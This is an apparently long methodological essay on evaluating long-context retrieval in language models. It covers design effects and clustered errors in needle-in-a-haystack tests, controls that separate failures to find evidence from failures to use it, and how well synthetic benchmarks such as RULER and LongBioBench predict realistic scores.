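*Not All Needles Are Found*, which adds invented facts to Balzac's novels, uses only joint prompts. Each contains 30 questions: ten about stated facts, ten that require an inference, and ten that check whether the model makes things up. A grader scores each answer separately, which avoids the all-or-nothing problem. But the number of questions never changes, so the results can't show whether a shorter list would have helped. With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 answered 98.4% and 99.4% of the stated-fact questions correctly, so the long list can't have hurt them much. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 78.7% correctly, and the long list may have contributed to its errors.

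A joint prompt also makes it easy to overestimate the amount of evidence. GPT-5 mini answered all ten stated-fact questions correctly when the facts were mostly near the two ends of the text, and none when they were concentrated in the middle. *Not All Needles Are Found* reports a significance test on these 20 answers, with a *p*-value of about 0.00001. The test assumes that the answers are independent, but each set of ten comes from a single reply. If the model treats one fact as missing in a reply, it may well treat them all as missing, so the comparison is closer to one observation against one. The model also scored zero on the concentrated facts with a stricter prompt, which suggests that the failure wasn't a fluke. Repeating the test with a few dozen new arrangements of the facts would give much stronger evidence.

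Separate prompts reduce this problem but don't remove it, because questions about the same passage still depend on it. If a model can't find the passage about Doval, it will probably get her birthplace, occupation, work city and hobby all wrong. It may fail because the passage is close to one about a person with a similar name, or because the language model that wrote the passage made an error. More generally, models find some passages easier than others (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*).

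Survey researchers have the same difficulty when they interview several people from each neighbourhood. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) takes its correction from Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. The design effect is the factor by which the grouping increases the variance of an average. For *m* questions per passage, it is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between passages. It is 0 if all passages are equally hard, and 1 if the model always gets either every question about a passage right or every one wrong.

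Suppose a test has 100 passages with ten questions each, and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 357 independent ones (1,000 / 2.8). If the model's accuracy is 80%, the 95% margin of error grows from 2.5 to 4.1 percentage points. The table shows other ways to get 1,000 answers, with the same accuracy and *ρ*.

| Passages | Questions per passage | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Margin (points) |
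| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | ±2.5 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.2 | 833 | ±2.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 | 357 | ±4.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 10.8 | 93 | ±8.1 |

Each additional question about the same passage adds less information than the one before. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies the same formula to repeated judgments of one item, points out that the information per item cannot exceed that of 1/*ρ* independent answers. If *ρ* is 0.2, the limit is five per passage, so 100 passages can't provide more information than 500 independent answers, however many questions the tester asks.

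The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error, which is about half of the 95% margin, with and without allowing for the grouping. Allowing for it made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has about three. If every passage had the same number of questions, these ratios would imply a *ρ* of about 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H.

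Variants of the same question are even more closely related. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of recommendations for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules, and *ρ* is about 0.9. Its thousands of questions therefore provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and accounting for this increases the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. A tester who asked for Doval's hobby in 45 different wordings would probably have the same problem.

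### Calculating the margin

A tester who has the results doesn't need to assume a value for *ρ*. Miller recommends the clustered standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σ_{i≠j} (*s*_ic − *s̄*)(*s*_jc − *s̄*)

SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of answers, *s*_ic is the score of answer *i* about passage *c*, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every pair of answers about the same passage. A pair increases the sum if both answers are right or both are wrong, and decreases it if only one is right. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for this calculation. It also reanalyses a public comparison of models, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

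The formula becomes unreliable when there are few passages. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even the clustered intervals were too narrow for small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each passage has its own difficulty. Perfect scores are common in retrieval tests, and the ordinary formula gives them a margin of zero, as though the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, an alternative for independent answers, runs from 96.3% to 100% when a model gets 100 out of 100.

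Passages can also share a context. If all 100 passages are in one context, the arrangement of the text affects every answer, and there is no way to calculate how much the score would change with a different arrangement. For example, the 55 one-key prompts in *Needle Threading* used only five haystacks. A tester should generate many contexts and treat all the answers from one context as a group.

### How many questions to ask about each passage

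For a fixed number of answers, one question per passage is always the most precise choice, but it requires the most passages. The best choice for a fixed budget depends on what a passage costs. If producing and checking a passage costs *P* and asking a question costs *Q*, the design effect implies that the most efficient number of questions per passage is

*m* = √( (*P* / *Q*) × (1 − *ρ*) / *ρ* )

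When *ρ* is 0.2 and a passage costs 25 times as much as a question, ten questions per passage is best. A templated passage costs almost nothing, so the formula gives a number below one, and the tester should ask only one question per passage. A generator as fast as PhantomWiki's makes it easy to create a new passage for each question.

It is worth asking more questions about each LLM-written passage mainly when people have to check the passages. Annotators spent two hours on each *MemoReason* document, and asking only one question about it would waste most of that time. The case is weaker without human checking, because asking a question that requires reading 128,000 tokens may cost more than having a model write a 100-word passage.

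The compression suite reflects this difference in cost. Three of its LLM-written sets are the same size as the example above, so an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of about four points. The margin for the 4,000 templated biographies would be 0.6 points at the same accuracy and *ρ*.

When a tester compares the two kinds of passage, adding templated passages improves precision only a little, because the smaller LLM-written set still limits it. Using the same records for both kinds, which a fair comparison needs anyway, helps more. The tester can then calculate the difference for each record, which removes much of the variation in difficulty that the two versions share. If each score has a margin of error of 4.1 points, the difference between two unrelated sets of passages has a margin of 5.9 points. With matched records and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the margin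 is 4.1 points.

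## Telling a failure to find from a failure to use

Even a precise score doesn't explain why a model got a question wrong. Suppose the question is "In which city does Henrike Doval work?" and the answer is Porto. The context also mentions a Henrik Duval, who works in Lisbon. A model can fail in at least five ways:

- It doesn't locate the needle, and replies that the text doesn't mention her work.
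- It locates a distractor and answers "Lisbon".
- It locates the right passage but misreads it and answers "Ghent", where she learned her craft.
- It finds the facts but can't combine them. Asked whether Doval works in the city where she was born, it says yes, although it can name both Leeds and Porto correctly.
- It writes the answer badly, for example as "Proto", or reaches its output limit before answering.

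Exact-match scoring gives all of these failures a zero. Missing the needle and picking a distractor are failures to find, while the other three are failures to use what the model found. A tester can often distinguish the two kinds by changing what the model reads or what it has to return.

### Giving only the relevant text

If a model answers correctly when the prompt contains only the needle, it understands the wording and can write the answer, so something about the haystack must have caused the original failure. If it still fails, it has some problem besides finding the needle.

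Xia asks the same questions with no evidence, with the full context, with passages chosen by a search program, and with only the evidence. The scores show how much of the possible benefit a model gets from the full context:

recovered share = (*S*(full) − *S*(none)) / (*S*(evidence) − *S*(none))

Here *S* is the F1 score in each condition. For Qwen3-14B, the overall averages give:

| Material | No evidence | Full context | Only the evidence | Recovered share |
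| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented facts, up to 16,000 tokens | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.995 | 52% |
| HotpotQA | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.795 | 79% |

The formula fails if the evidence doesn't raise the score, as happened in 10 of the 38 groups of HotpotQA questions. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) uses a similar series of conditions. It names noise as the cause of the loss from adding distractors, and retrieval as the cause of the gap in score between supplying documents and supplying the concepts they contain.

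Removing only part of the haystack is less informative. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports results on BABILong, a test that hides simple reasoning problems in long text. Cutting only distracting text until a quarter of the context remained raised the score of Anthropic's Haiku model from 0.196 to 0.279. Haiku may have failed the remaining questions because of the leftover distractors or because it couldn't do the reasoning. Testing it with only the evidence in the prompt would help separate these two causes.

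### Text that may never have reached the model

Xia also varied context length, with needles spread evenly over ten depths. The results for Qwen3-14B are oddly regular. The last row is the recovered share multiplied by the length.

| Context length (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovered share | 98% | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Share × length (tokens) | 3,900 | 4,900 | 4,800 | 4,800 |

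At 32,000 tokens, the model found none of the needles in the first eight tenths of the context, about half of those in the ninth tenth, and all of those in the last. Xia interprets this as a failure to use the evidence, one that worsens as the context gets longer and depends on the needle's position. But the model behaves as if it had only about the last 5,000 tokens, whatever the context length. Software that silently cut off the start of the prompt would produce the same pattern.

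Truncation isn't certain, because Xia set the software's window to 32,768 tokens and left the 32,000-token contexts out of the main comparison to avoid this problem. Yet the pattern already appears at 8,000 tokens, where the prompt should have fitted easily. Qwen2.5-14B has almost the same scores, although Luo and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen2.5 model retrieved nearly every RULER needle at that length. If the software did cut the prompts, the 52% in the earlier table is also too low. Comparing the number of tokens sent with the number processed would show whether it cut them.

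### Scoring the evidence along with the answer

A tester can number the lines of the context and ask the model to cite the ones that support its answer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* scores the answer, the evidence, and the two together. The evidence counts as right only if the model cites every necessary line. In one experiment, GPT-5 answered 50 questions about news articles, each requiring two to four facts. The context held all the articles it needed and 20 others. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of questions:

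| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cited all the evidence | 14 | 4 |
| Missed some evidence | 29 | 3 |

The four wrong answers with complete evidence look like failures to use it. The three without may be failures to find.

The 29 right answers with incomplete evidence are harder to interpret, because GPT-5 may have remembered the news, guessed, or used a line without citing it. Many of the questions evidently don't require all the listed facts. When GPT-5 received only the four best results from a search program, it answered 58% of the questions correctly, although those results contained all the listed facts for only 14% of them.

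Its evidence score in that condition was 38%, which should be impossible if only 14% of the prompts contained all the evidence. The scorer apparently doesn't count facts that the search missed, so evidence scores for search results and full articles aren't comparable.

A missing citation can also mean that the model didn't need the line. In another experiment, one needle says that a character is lactose intolerant, a second says that cappuccino contains milk, and the question asks who can't drink a cappuccino. Across all the two-needle questions, GPT-4o cited the needle about the character 71.3% of the time and the one about the food or drink 20.9% of the time. GPT-4o surely knows that cappuccino contains milk, so it may not have needed the second needle, though *The Bottleneck* treats the missing citations as a retrieval failure. The version with false second needles, such as one saying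 that black coffee contains milk, is a better test because the model can't answer from general knowledge. In that version, accuracy fell from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 79% to 72% for GLM-5.2.

Asking for citations can also change the answers. On the news questions, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 68% to 82% but lowered the accuracy of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model, from 75.5% to 48.2%. A tester should therefore run the questions both with and without a request for citations.

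*MemTrace* (2026) tests systems that store and search long histories. The systems failed 69% to 88% of the time on hard questions whose evidence a simple search program could reach. But the program ran separately, so its success doesn't prove that the systems themselves found the evidence.

### Deleting the needle or moving it

LongBioBench deletes the needle to test whether a model reports that a fact is missing. Deletion can also help explain a wrong answer. If the model answers "Lisbon" both with and without the needle about Doval, the answer comes from somewhere else. Deleting the sentence about Duval next would show whether that sentence was the source. If the model answers "Porto" even without the needle, the answer was a guess or came from another sentence.

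A refusal can also result from a failure to find. GPT-5 refused 32% of answerable questions about research papers when given three search results, and 16% when given the full text of 11 papers. Refusing is reasonable if the search program has missed the paragraph with the answer, so some of the refusals with search results are failures of the search program, not of GPT-5.

A tester can put the needle next to the question, instead of deleting it, so that the model barely has to search. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of reasoning tasks placed at the end of a 64,000-token context and 8% of those in the middle. In 8,000-token contexts, repeating the task at the end raised accuracy to the level of tasks originally placed there, but this worked less well at 64,000 tokens. Position therefore seems to explain the failures in the shorter contexts,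 while something else seems to contribute in the longer ones.

### Reciting the evidence and still failing

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to make the evidence as easy as possible to find. They split each short problem into evidence and a question. They put the evidence in one piece at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and Paul Graham's essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only an exact copy.

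With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited the text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but its accuracy on the exam fell by 24.2%. Llama and a 7B Mistral model showed similar gaps on most of the other tasks.

To remove distraction, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with spaces, and then with tokens hidden from the model's attention. Hidden tokens still count as positions, so the evidence stays just as far from the question. Llama's scores fell anyway, in percent:

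| Task | No filler | 30,000 hidden tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding three of 50 listed variables | 97.0 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1 | 66.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3 | 7.3 |

Moving the evidence next to the question, with the spaces before both, didn't prevent the decline either. Llama lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%.

Because the model recites the evidence and solves the problem in separate runs, its recital shows that it can find the evidence, but not that it did so while solving the problem. It may easily find text at the start of its prompt when told to recite it, yet overlook the same text when asked to solve a problem at the end.

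In a further experiment, Mistral recited the evidence from the long prompt and then solved the problem in a new, short prompt containing only what it had recited. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, its GSM8K score rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, compared with 76.2% for the same two-step method without filler. So most of the original errors weren't due to an inability to find the evidence.

The commercial models had smaller losses, with one exception. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost one point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 lost four, but Claude fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so Claude must often have given no usable choice, perhaps replying that part of the question was missing. Claude's published results are also identical for programming and for adding variables, so at least one of the two is probably a mistake.

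Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, questions whether hiding tokens is a fair way to test length, because it leaves a long gap in the positions, which a model never encounters in training. Liu reproduced the drop on MMLU with two other models, then tried the method on sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96% to 99% of the time when the neutral filler was visible and about half the time when the same filler was hidden.

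Spaces can also lower scores. The same model scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of spaces. In general, though, Du and colleagues found that spaces lowered scores less than essays did. They have good evidence that a model can fail to use text it can find, but weaker evidence that length alone is the cause.

Liu's own explanation, competition from similar sentences, has a different problem, which is that a text with two codes for the river has no single right answer. A model that found both sentences and picked one at random would fail half the time. Accuracy was at least 97% in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens if no other sentence gave a code for the river, and 25% to 52% if at least one did. Distractors that had the same sentence pattern but were about other things made almost no difference.

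### Whether the two studies conflict

The titles of the two studies seem to contradict each other, but they use "retrieval" for different things.

| | Du and colleagues | *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning of "retrieval" | the model finds text in its own prompt | a search program chooses text for the prompt |
| Tasks | mathematics, an exam, programming, adding variables | questions that mostly combine facts from several places |
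| Text | short problems with essays, spaces or hidden tokens | news, research papers, books, and a pool of LLM-written facts |
| Models | two small open models, three commercial ones | ten commercial models, three open ones |
| Comparison | the same problem in short and long prompts | search results and longer texts |
| Main result | accuracy falls even if the model can recite the evidence | search often leaves out some of the evidence |

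In the news experiment, the search program ranked 6,296 pieces of text by similarity to the question. Its top ten results contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the 50 test questions correctly from ten results and 86% from the full articles. The comparison favors long contexts, as *The Bottleneck* acknowledges, because the program had to search 609 articles while the long context always included the right ones.

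These results are compatible, because a long prompt can lower a model's accuracy and a search program that leaves out a fact can lower it further. *The Bottleneck* cites Du and colleagues as evidence that longer contexts lower accuracy. Its news comparison can't measure the loss from length, since no condition gives GPT-5 only the necessary sentences.

The two studies also agree that strong models lose little accuracy on easy tasks in long contexts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of two-fact questions about invented companies and people in contexts of up to a million characters. GPT-4o added variables perfectly at every length Du and colleagues tried. For the news questions, it is too strong to conclude that the models weren't reading the evidence, because GPT-5 cited all of it for four of its seven wrong answers.

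### Counting with and without written reasoning

A counting task requires a model to find every needle and keep track of how many it has found. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) inserted 1 to 20 records, each giving a city's audit score, into Graham's essays and asked how many records there were. They tested 12 models or pairs of related models, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The table gives the average accuracy for some of them, in percent.

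| Model | Direct, 1K–20K tokens | With reasoning, 1K–20K | Direct, 1K–100K | With reasoning, 1K–100K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3 | 96.5 | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.7 | 98.0 | 29.1 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8 | 98.8 | 39.7 | 87.6 |
| Nemotron Nano v2 9B | 17.9 | 60.4 | – | – |

Without reasoning, median accuracy in 1,000-token texts was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. A text that short is easy to search, so the models probably found the records but failed to count them. Reasoning helps because the model can list the records one at a time. The list also helps the tester tell the two failures apart. If it is complete but the total is wrong, the model failed to combine the records. A missing record suggests that the model didn't find it.

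In one case, reasoning made the results worse. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 attempts without reasoning and 14 of 30 with it. Of the 16 wrong replies with reasoning, 12 reached the 4,096-token limit before giving a total, and four gave a wrong number.

The 12 unfinished replies might still have failed with a higher limit. Nine were repeating phrases, and the other three were listing years, paragraph numbers or records that may not have existed. Some of these models may have kept writing because they hadn't found the record. The text was also unusually long for Qwen3-32B, whose original context is 32,768 tokens. Shan and colleagues had switched off YaRN, a method for extending that context. In a separate run with YaRN on, reasoning gave higher average accuracy at every length.

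### Copying errors

A model can also find a value and copy it wrongly, or print the wrong digit because of random sampling. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that leading models copy long strings less accurately as the strings grow, especially if they contain many repeated parts. An inexact copy is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to find the text. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes agents that retrieve the correct evidence but later misstate values in their reasoning or code.

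Reasoning before a lookup may make copying worse. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models solve a mathematics problem whose answer is the key they must look up. They solve the problem about as well at every context length, but retrieve the value much less accurately than when they are given the key. Models often invent the value even when the experimenters insert the right key into the reply, along with the exact words that precede the value. *RecaLLM* attributes this mainly to a failure to copy. But a model that has the key must still find the value beside it, so the replies alone can't rule out a failure to find.

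### Looking inside the model

Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to read information from a model's internal numbers. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) reports that probes could identify the position of the needed information even when the model answered wrongly, so the models seemed to have found the evidence without using it.

However, a probe may read information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Shan and colleagues could estimate from a model's internal numbers how many records it had passed, but changing those numbers in the direction they had identified didn't reliably raise or lower its answer. Disabling the parts of the model that attended to the records did change the count, which is better evidence that the model uses those parts. The Global Eviction Ratio also requires access to the model's internals, specifically its cache.

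The table matches each failure with a control. Several controls need templated text because the tester must know every value in the context and be sure that deleting one sentence removes the fact. A test for misreading needs varied prose and, for comparison, a templated passage generated from the same record.

| Failure | Control | Sign of this failure | Text needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software cut the prompt | compare tokens sent with tokens processed | the numbers differ | either kind |
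| Missed the needle | supply only the needle, or repeat it next to the question | accuracy recovers | either kind |
| Chose a distractor | look up the wrong answer in the records and delete its sentence | the wrong answer disappears | templated |
| Guessed or already knew the answer | delete the needle | the right answer remains | templated |
| Misread the wording | supply only the passage, as a template and as prose | right from the template, wrong from the prose | varied prose |
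| Failed to combine facts | ask for each fact, then for the conclusion | right facts, wrong conclusion | templated |
| Wrote the answer badly | raise the output limit, take the most likely tokens, ask for line numbers | right line, but a garbled or unfinished answer | either kind |
| Located the needle internally but didn't use it | probe the model and disable parts of it | the location is readable, and the answer doesn't depend on it | no behavioural test can settle this |

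## Whether synthetic scores predict performance on real documents

A tester may understand why a model fails on invented biographies without knowing how well it will handle contracts, novels or search results. To find out whether synthetic scores predict performance on real documents, researchers give many models both a synthetic test and a set of realistic tasks, then check whether both produce the same ranking.

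### HELMET

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with six categories of realistic tasks and one of synthetic recall, and tested 59 models on it. Three of the four recall tasks come from RULER. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100, for contexts of 128,000 tokens.

| Category | What the model has to do | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ProLong-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
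| Synthetic recall | look up values by their keys | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.8 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | answer questions from Wikipedia passages that a search system picked | 70.2 | 38.1 | 63.2 |
| Citations | answer, and cite a passage for each sentence | 44.3 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| Re-ranking | put web passages in order of relevance | 50.0 | 7.2 | 22.5 |
| Long-document questions | answer questions about novels and film scripts | 59.3 | 12.6 | 43.9 |
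| Summarisation | summarise novels and legal cases | 43.2 | 36.6 | 29.2 |
| Learning from examples | classify a text after reading many labelled ones | 86.3 | 61.0 | 86.5 |

These models are about five points apart on synthetic recall and between 14 and 47 points apart in every other category.

Yen and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between synthetic and realistic tasks at 128,000 tokens for 35 models trained to follow instructions. The original needle test correlated at no more than 0.8 with any realistic category, and RULER's average was below 0.85. No synthetic task averaged more than 0.8. Yen and colleagues call simple synthetic tasks poor predictors, which seems harsh for correlations close to those limits.

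The results are weak partly because most models score close to either 100% or zero on the needle test, so it can't rank them. MRCR may soon have the same problem, since the best scores are already close to the maximum. The RULER task whose filler is all distractors spreads the models out more and better predicts scores on the realistic tasks. In general, synthetic tasks with more complex questions and more distracting text correlated more strongly with the realistic ones.

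Questions from HotpotQA, surrounded by Wikipedia passages on related subjects, were even better predictors. Scores on them increased almost linearly with scores on questions about novels. Yen and colleagues therefore recommend such tasks for quick checks during development. Some of this correlation may come from the format, because both tasks ask for short answers to questions about real text.

At least one of the synthetic scores looks wrong. Yen and colleagues report 45.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the needle test and 65.3% on RULER, both at 128,000 tokens. Hsieh and colleagues had measured 100% for a single needle in essays and 94.4% for RULER as a whole. The two versions of RULER differ slightly, but that can't explain the needle result. Refused or failed requests seem a more likely cause than an inability to find the sentence.

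One such score can greatly change the correlation in a small sample. Yen and colleagues list RULER and HELMET scores for six well-known models, and the rank correlation between them is 0.14. Replacing Gemini's 65.3% with 94.4% raises it to 0.66. One such score would have a much smaller effect among 35 models, but it would probably still make the synthetic tests look like worse predictors than they are.

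Claude's low scores on the realistic tasks also have little to do with finding text. It often left out the citations, rankings or category labels that the prompt asked for, and it sometimes refused to answer because of copyright. Yen and colleagues argue that a benchmark should penalise these failures because users need models to follow instructions. That is reasonable, but no retrieval test could have predicted the failures. Scores in the realistic categories don't all predict each other either, since citations and learning from examples had low correlations with most of the rest.

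### LongBioBench's correlation of 0.853

Yang and colleagues think a synthetic test can predict realistic scores well if the needle fits the surrounding text. Across 12 models at 128,000 tokens, scores on LongBioBench, which uses templated biographies, have a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET scores. They report a correlation of 0.559 for RULER.

Their wording makes the second figure somewhat ambiguous. Taken literally, 0.559 is the correlation between LongBioBench and RULER, which would not measure how well RULER predicts HELMET. The contrast supports their argument only if 0.559 is RULER's correlation with HELMET, so the following calculation assumes that it is.

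Twelve models are few for estimating a correlation. If these are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line, an approximate 95% interval comes from converting each correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), or 1/3 for 12 models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 1/3 = 0.653 and converting back gives:

| Test | *r* | *z* | Interval for *z* | Interval for *r* |
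| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongBioBench | 0.853 | 1.267 | 0.614 to 1.920 | 0.55 to 0.96 |
| RULER | 0.559 | 0.631 | −0.022 to 1.285 | −0.02 to 0.86 |

The intervals overlap a good deal, but LongBioBench could still be the better predictor, because both correlations use the same 12 models and the same HELMET scores. Some of the sampling error therefore affects both correlations and cancels out in the comparison. Williams's test allows for this, but it also requires the correlation between LongBioBench and RULER. The *p*-value for the difference is about 0.13 if that correlation is 0.5, and about 0.02 if it is 0.8.

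The 0.853 correlation may also depend on which models are compared. Seven of the models in LongBioBench's published results at 128,000 tokens also have published HELMET scores. For those seven, the equally weighted average of LongBioBench's three categories has a correlation of only about 0.47 with HELMET. Llama 3.3 70B averages 10 on LongBioBench and 48.2 on HELMET, while Qwen2.5-7B-1M averages 65 and 41.3. Seven models are too few to contradict the 0.853 figure.

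LongBioBench's text comes from templates, and so does the text in the RULER tasks whose scores agree best with HELMET's. A test therefore seems able to rank models roughly as realistic tasks do without fluent LLM-written prose. Competing facts may matter more than such prose. But neither comparison includes LLM-written passages, so they might still improve the prediction.

### Separating long-context ability from general ability

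Scores on any two long-context tests correlate partly because a model that reasons well and follows instructions will tend to score higher on both. This part of the correlation is unrelated to length, since it would also appear between two short tests.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, a separate project from LongBioBench, try to remove this factor. They take documents and questions from existing datasets and add other documents of the same kind until the context reaches a chosen length. For question answering, they drop questions that a model can answer without the context. They then measure a model's base ability, its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and express each longer result relative to it:

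LongScore = (score at the longer length − base ability) / base ability

The table gives results for four models, with the last two columns averaged over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Base ability | Average score | LongScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

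The larger Qwen model ranks first by average score but last by LongScore, where Llama 3.1 8B ranks first. The ranking also changes on RULER, where Yi-34B overtakes Llama 3.1 70B once the scores are relative to base ability.

LongScore is useful for comparing methods of extending a model's context, but weak models can score well on it. A model that always guessed among four options would score about 25% at every length and get a LongScore of zero, which is better than any model in the table. On these results, Qwen2.5-14B is still a better choice than Llama 3.1 8B for reading long reports, because its answers are also better on average in the long contexts.

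The same idea could improve the comparison between synthetic and realistic tests. A tester could correlate models' declines from short to long contexts instead of their scores at 128,000 tokens. If the models that decline most on LongBioBench also decline most on HELMET, general ability is a much less likely explanation for the correlation.

### Wikipedia pages chosen by search systems

HaystackCraft, a benchmark that Li and colleagues released in October 2025, uses harder distractors than *100-LongBench*, which picks its extra documents at random. HaystackCraft has 500 questions from Natural Questions and MuSiQue, and four fifths of the questions require more than one article to answer. For each question, a search system ranks almost 7 million Wikipedia articles by relevance. The context contains every article needed for the answer, and the highest-ranked other articles fill the remaining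 space.

They compare a system that matches words with one that uses embeddings to match meaning. The table gives token F1, in percent, with the articles in the order the system ranked them.

| Model | Only the needed articles | 128K, matched by words | 128K, matched by meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 76.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 61.8 | 45.9 | 42.4 |
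| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7 | 30.7 | 25.9 |

All 12 models in this experiment did worse as the context grew. In the longer contexts, articles that matched by meaning were harder for 11 of the 12, but the choice of search system usually mattered far less than the choice of model.

A synthetic test would have partly predicted these results. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 48.2% to 30.7% between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens with articles matched by words, and it also fell sharply between those lengths on LongBioBench. But a high recall score didn't guarantee a good result. Qwen2.5-14B-1M scored 97.8 on HELMET's synthetic recall at 128,000 tokens, yet it lost 16 to 19 points here.

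Li and colleagues also re-ranked the articles by the links between them, which favours pages that other relevant pages link to. This raised Llama 3.1 70B's score by as much as 44%. They attribute such gains to the distractors being less harmful. However, re-ranking tends to move the needed articles closer to the start of the context, so position may account for part of the gain. In a separate comparison, ranking the articles instead of shuffling them helped some models and hurt others.

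HaystackCraft also tests models that help choose their own context. In an experiment with 100 questions, models read the articles, rewrote the question, and received new search results before answering. One question asked which body of water is near the place where John Dury died. Gemma 3 12B mistook his birthplace, Edinburgh, for the place where he died and put Edinburgh into the new question. This made the next search more likely to return pages about the wrong city, and the model never corrected its mistake. A test with a fixed context can't reveal this kind of failure. More rounds of rewriting and searching generally lowered scores, even for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

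### A study with 172 billion tokens

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models on a far larger scale. Despite the title, all the documents are synthetic. A program fills a database with invented facts and uses templates to turn them into documents, much as LongBioBench does. Some questions are about people or things that don't exist, or about details missing from a document, so any specific answer to these must be invented.

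At 32,000 tokens, the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of these questions, and other leading models did so for 5% to 7%. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and every model tested at 200,000 tokens exceeded 10%. The 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens did not include GLM 4.5, one of the strongest at 32,000, so the higher rates there partly reflect a change of models. GLM 4.5's accuracy over all questions fell from about 97% at 32,000 tokens to 87% at 128,000, which is clearer evidence that length affects performance.

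Models that found facts about equally well could differ widely in how often they invented them. At 32,000 tokens and temperature 0, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 235B were both about 90% accurate overall, but their rates of invention were 14.9% and 22.8%. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but at higher temperatures most models invented fewer answers and were less likely to get stuck repeating themselves.

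The study's 172 billion tokens make it sound more conclusive than it is. Nearly all of them are input, and Roig ran each configuration eight times at each of four temperatures. Repeated runs give a precise estimate of how a model does on these documents, but not of how often it would invent an answer about a company's real contracts, which may contain ambiguous clauses, outdated versions and exceptions that no template includes.

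### What real documents add and what they cost

Two pages in a set of real documents may happen to state the same fact in different words, give conflicting dates, or describe people with similar careers. A model has to handle these overlaps and conflicts in ordinary use, but they make its errors harder to explain. HaystackCraft keeps the needed articles out of the filler, but another article may still contain the answer. Yen and colleagues avoid this in their retrieval-augmented tasks by using only distractor passages that don't contain the answer, which makes the test more controlled but less like a real search.

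The answers are also less certain. Li and colleagues had to check their questions by hand because Wikipedia had changed since other researchers wrote the questions. Even a good question can have a reference answer that is too narrow. When asked for the year in which the Brazilian republic began, GPT-5 answered "15 November 1889", which gets a token F1 of 0.5 because the reference is "1889".

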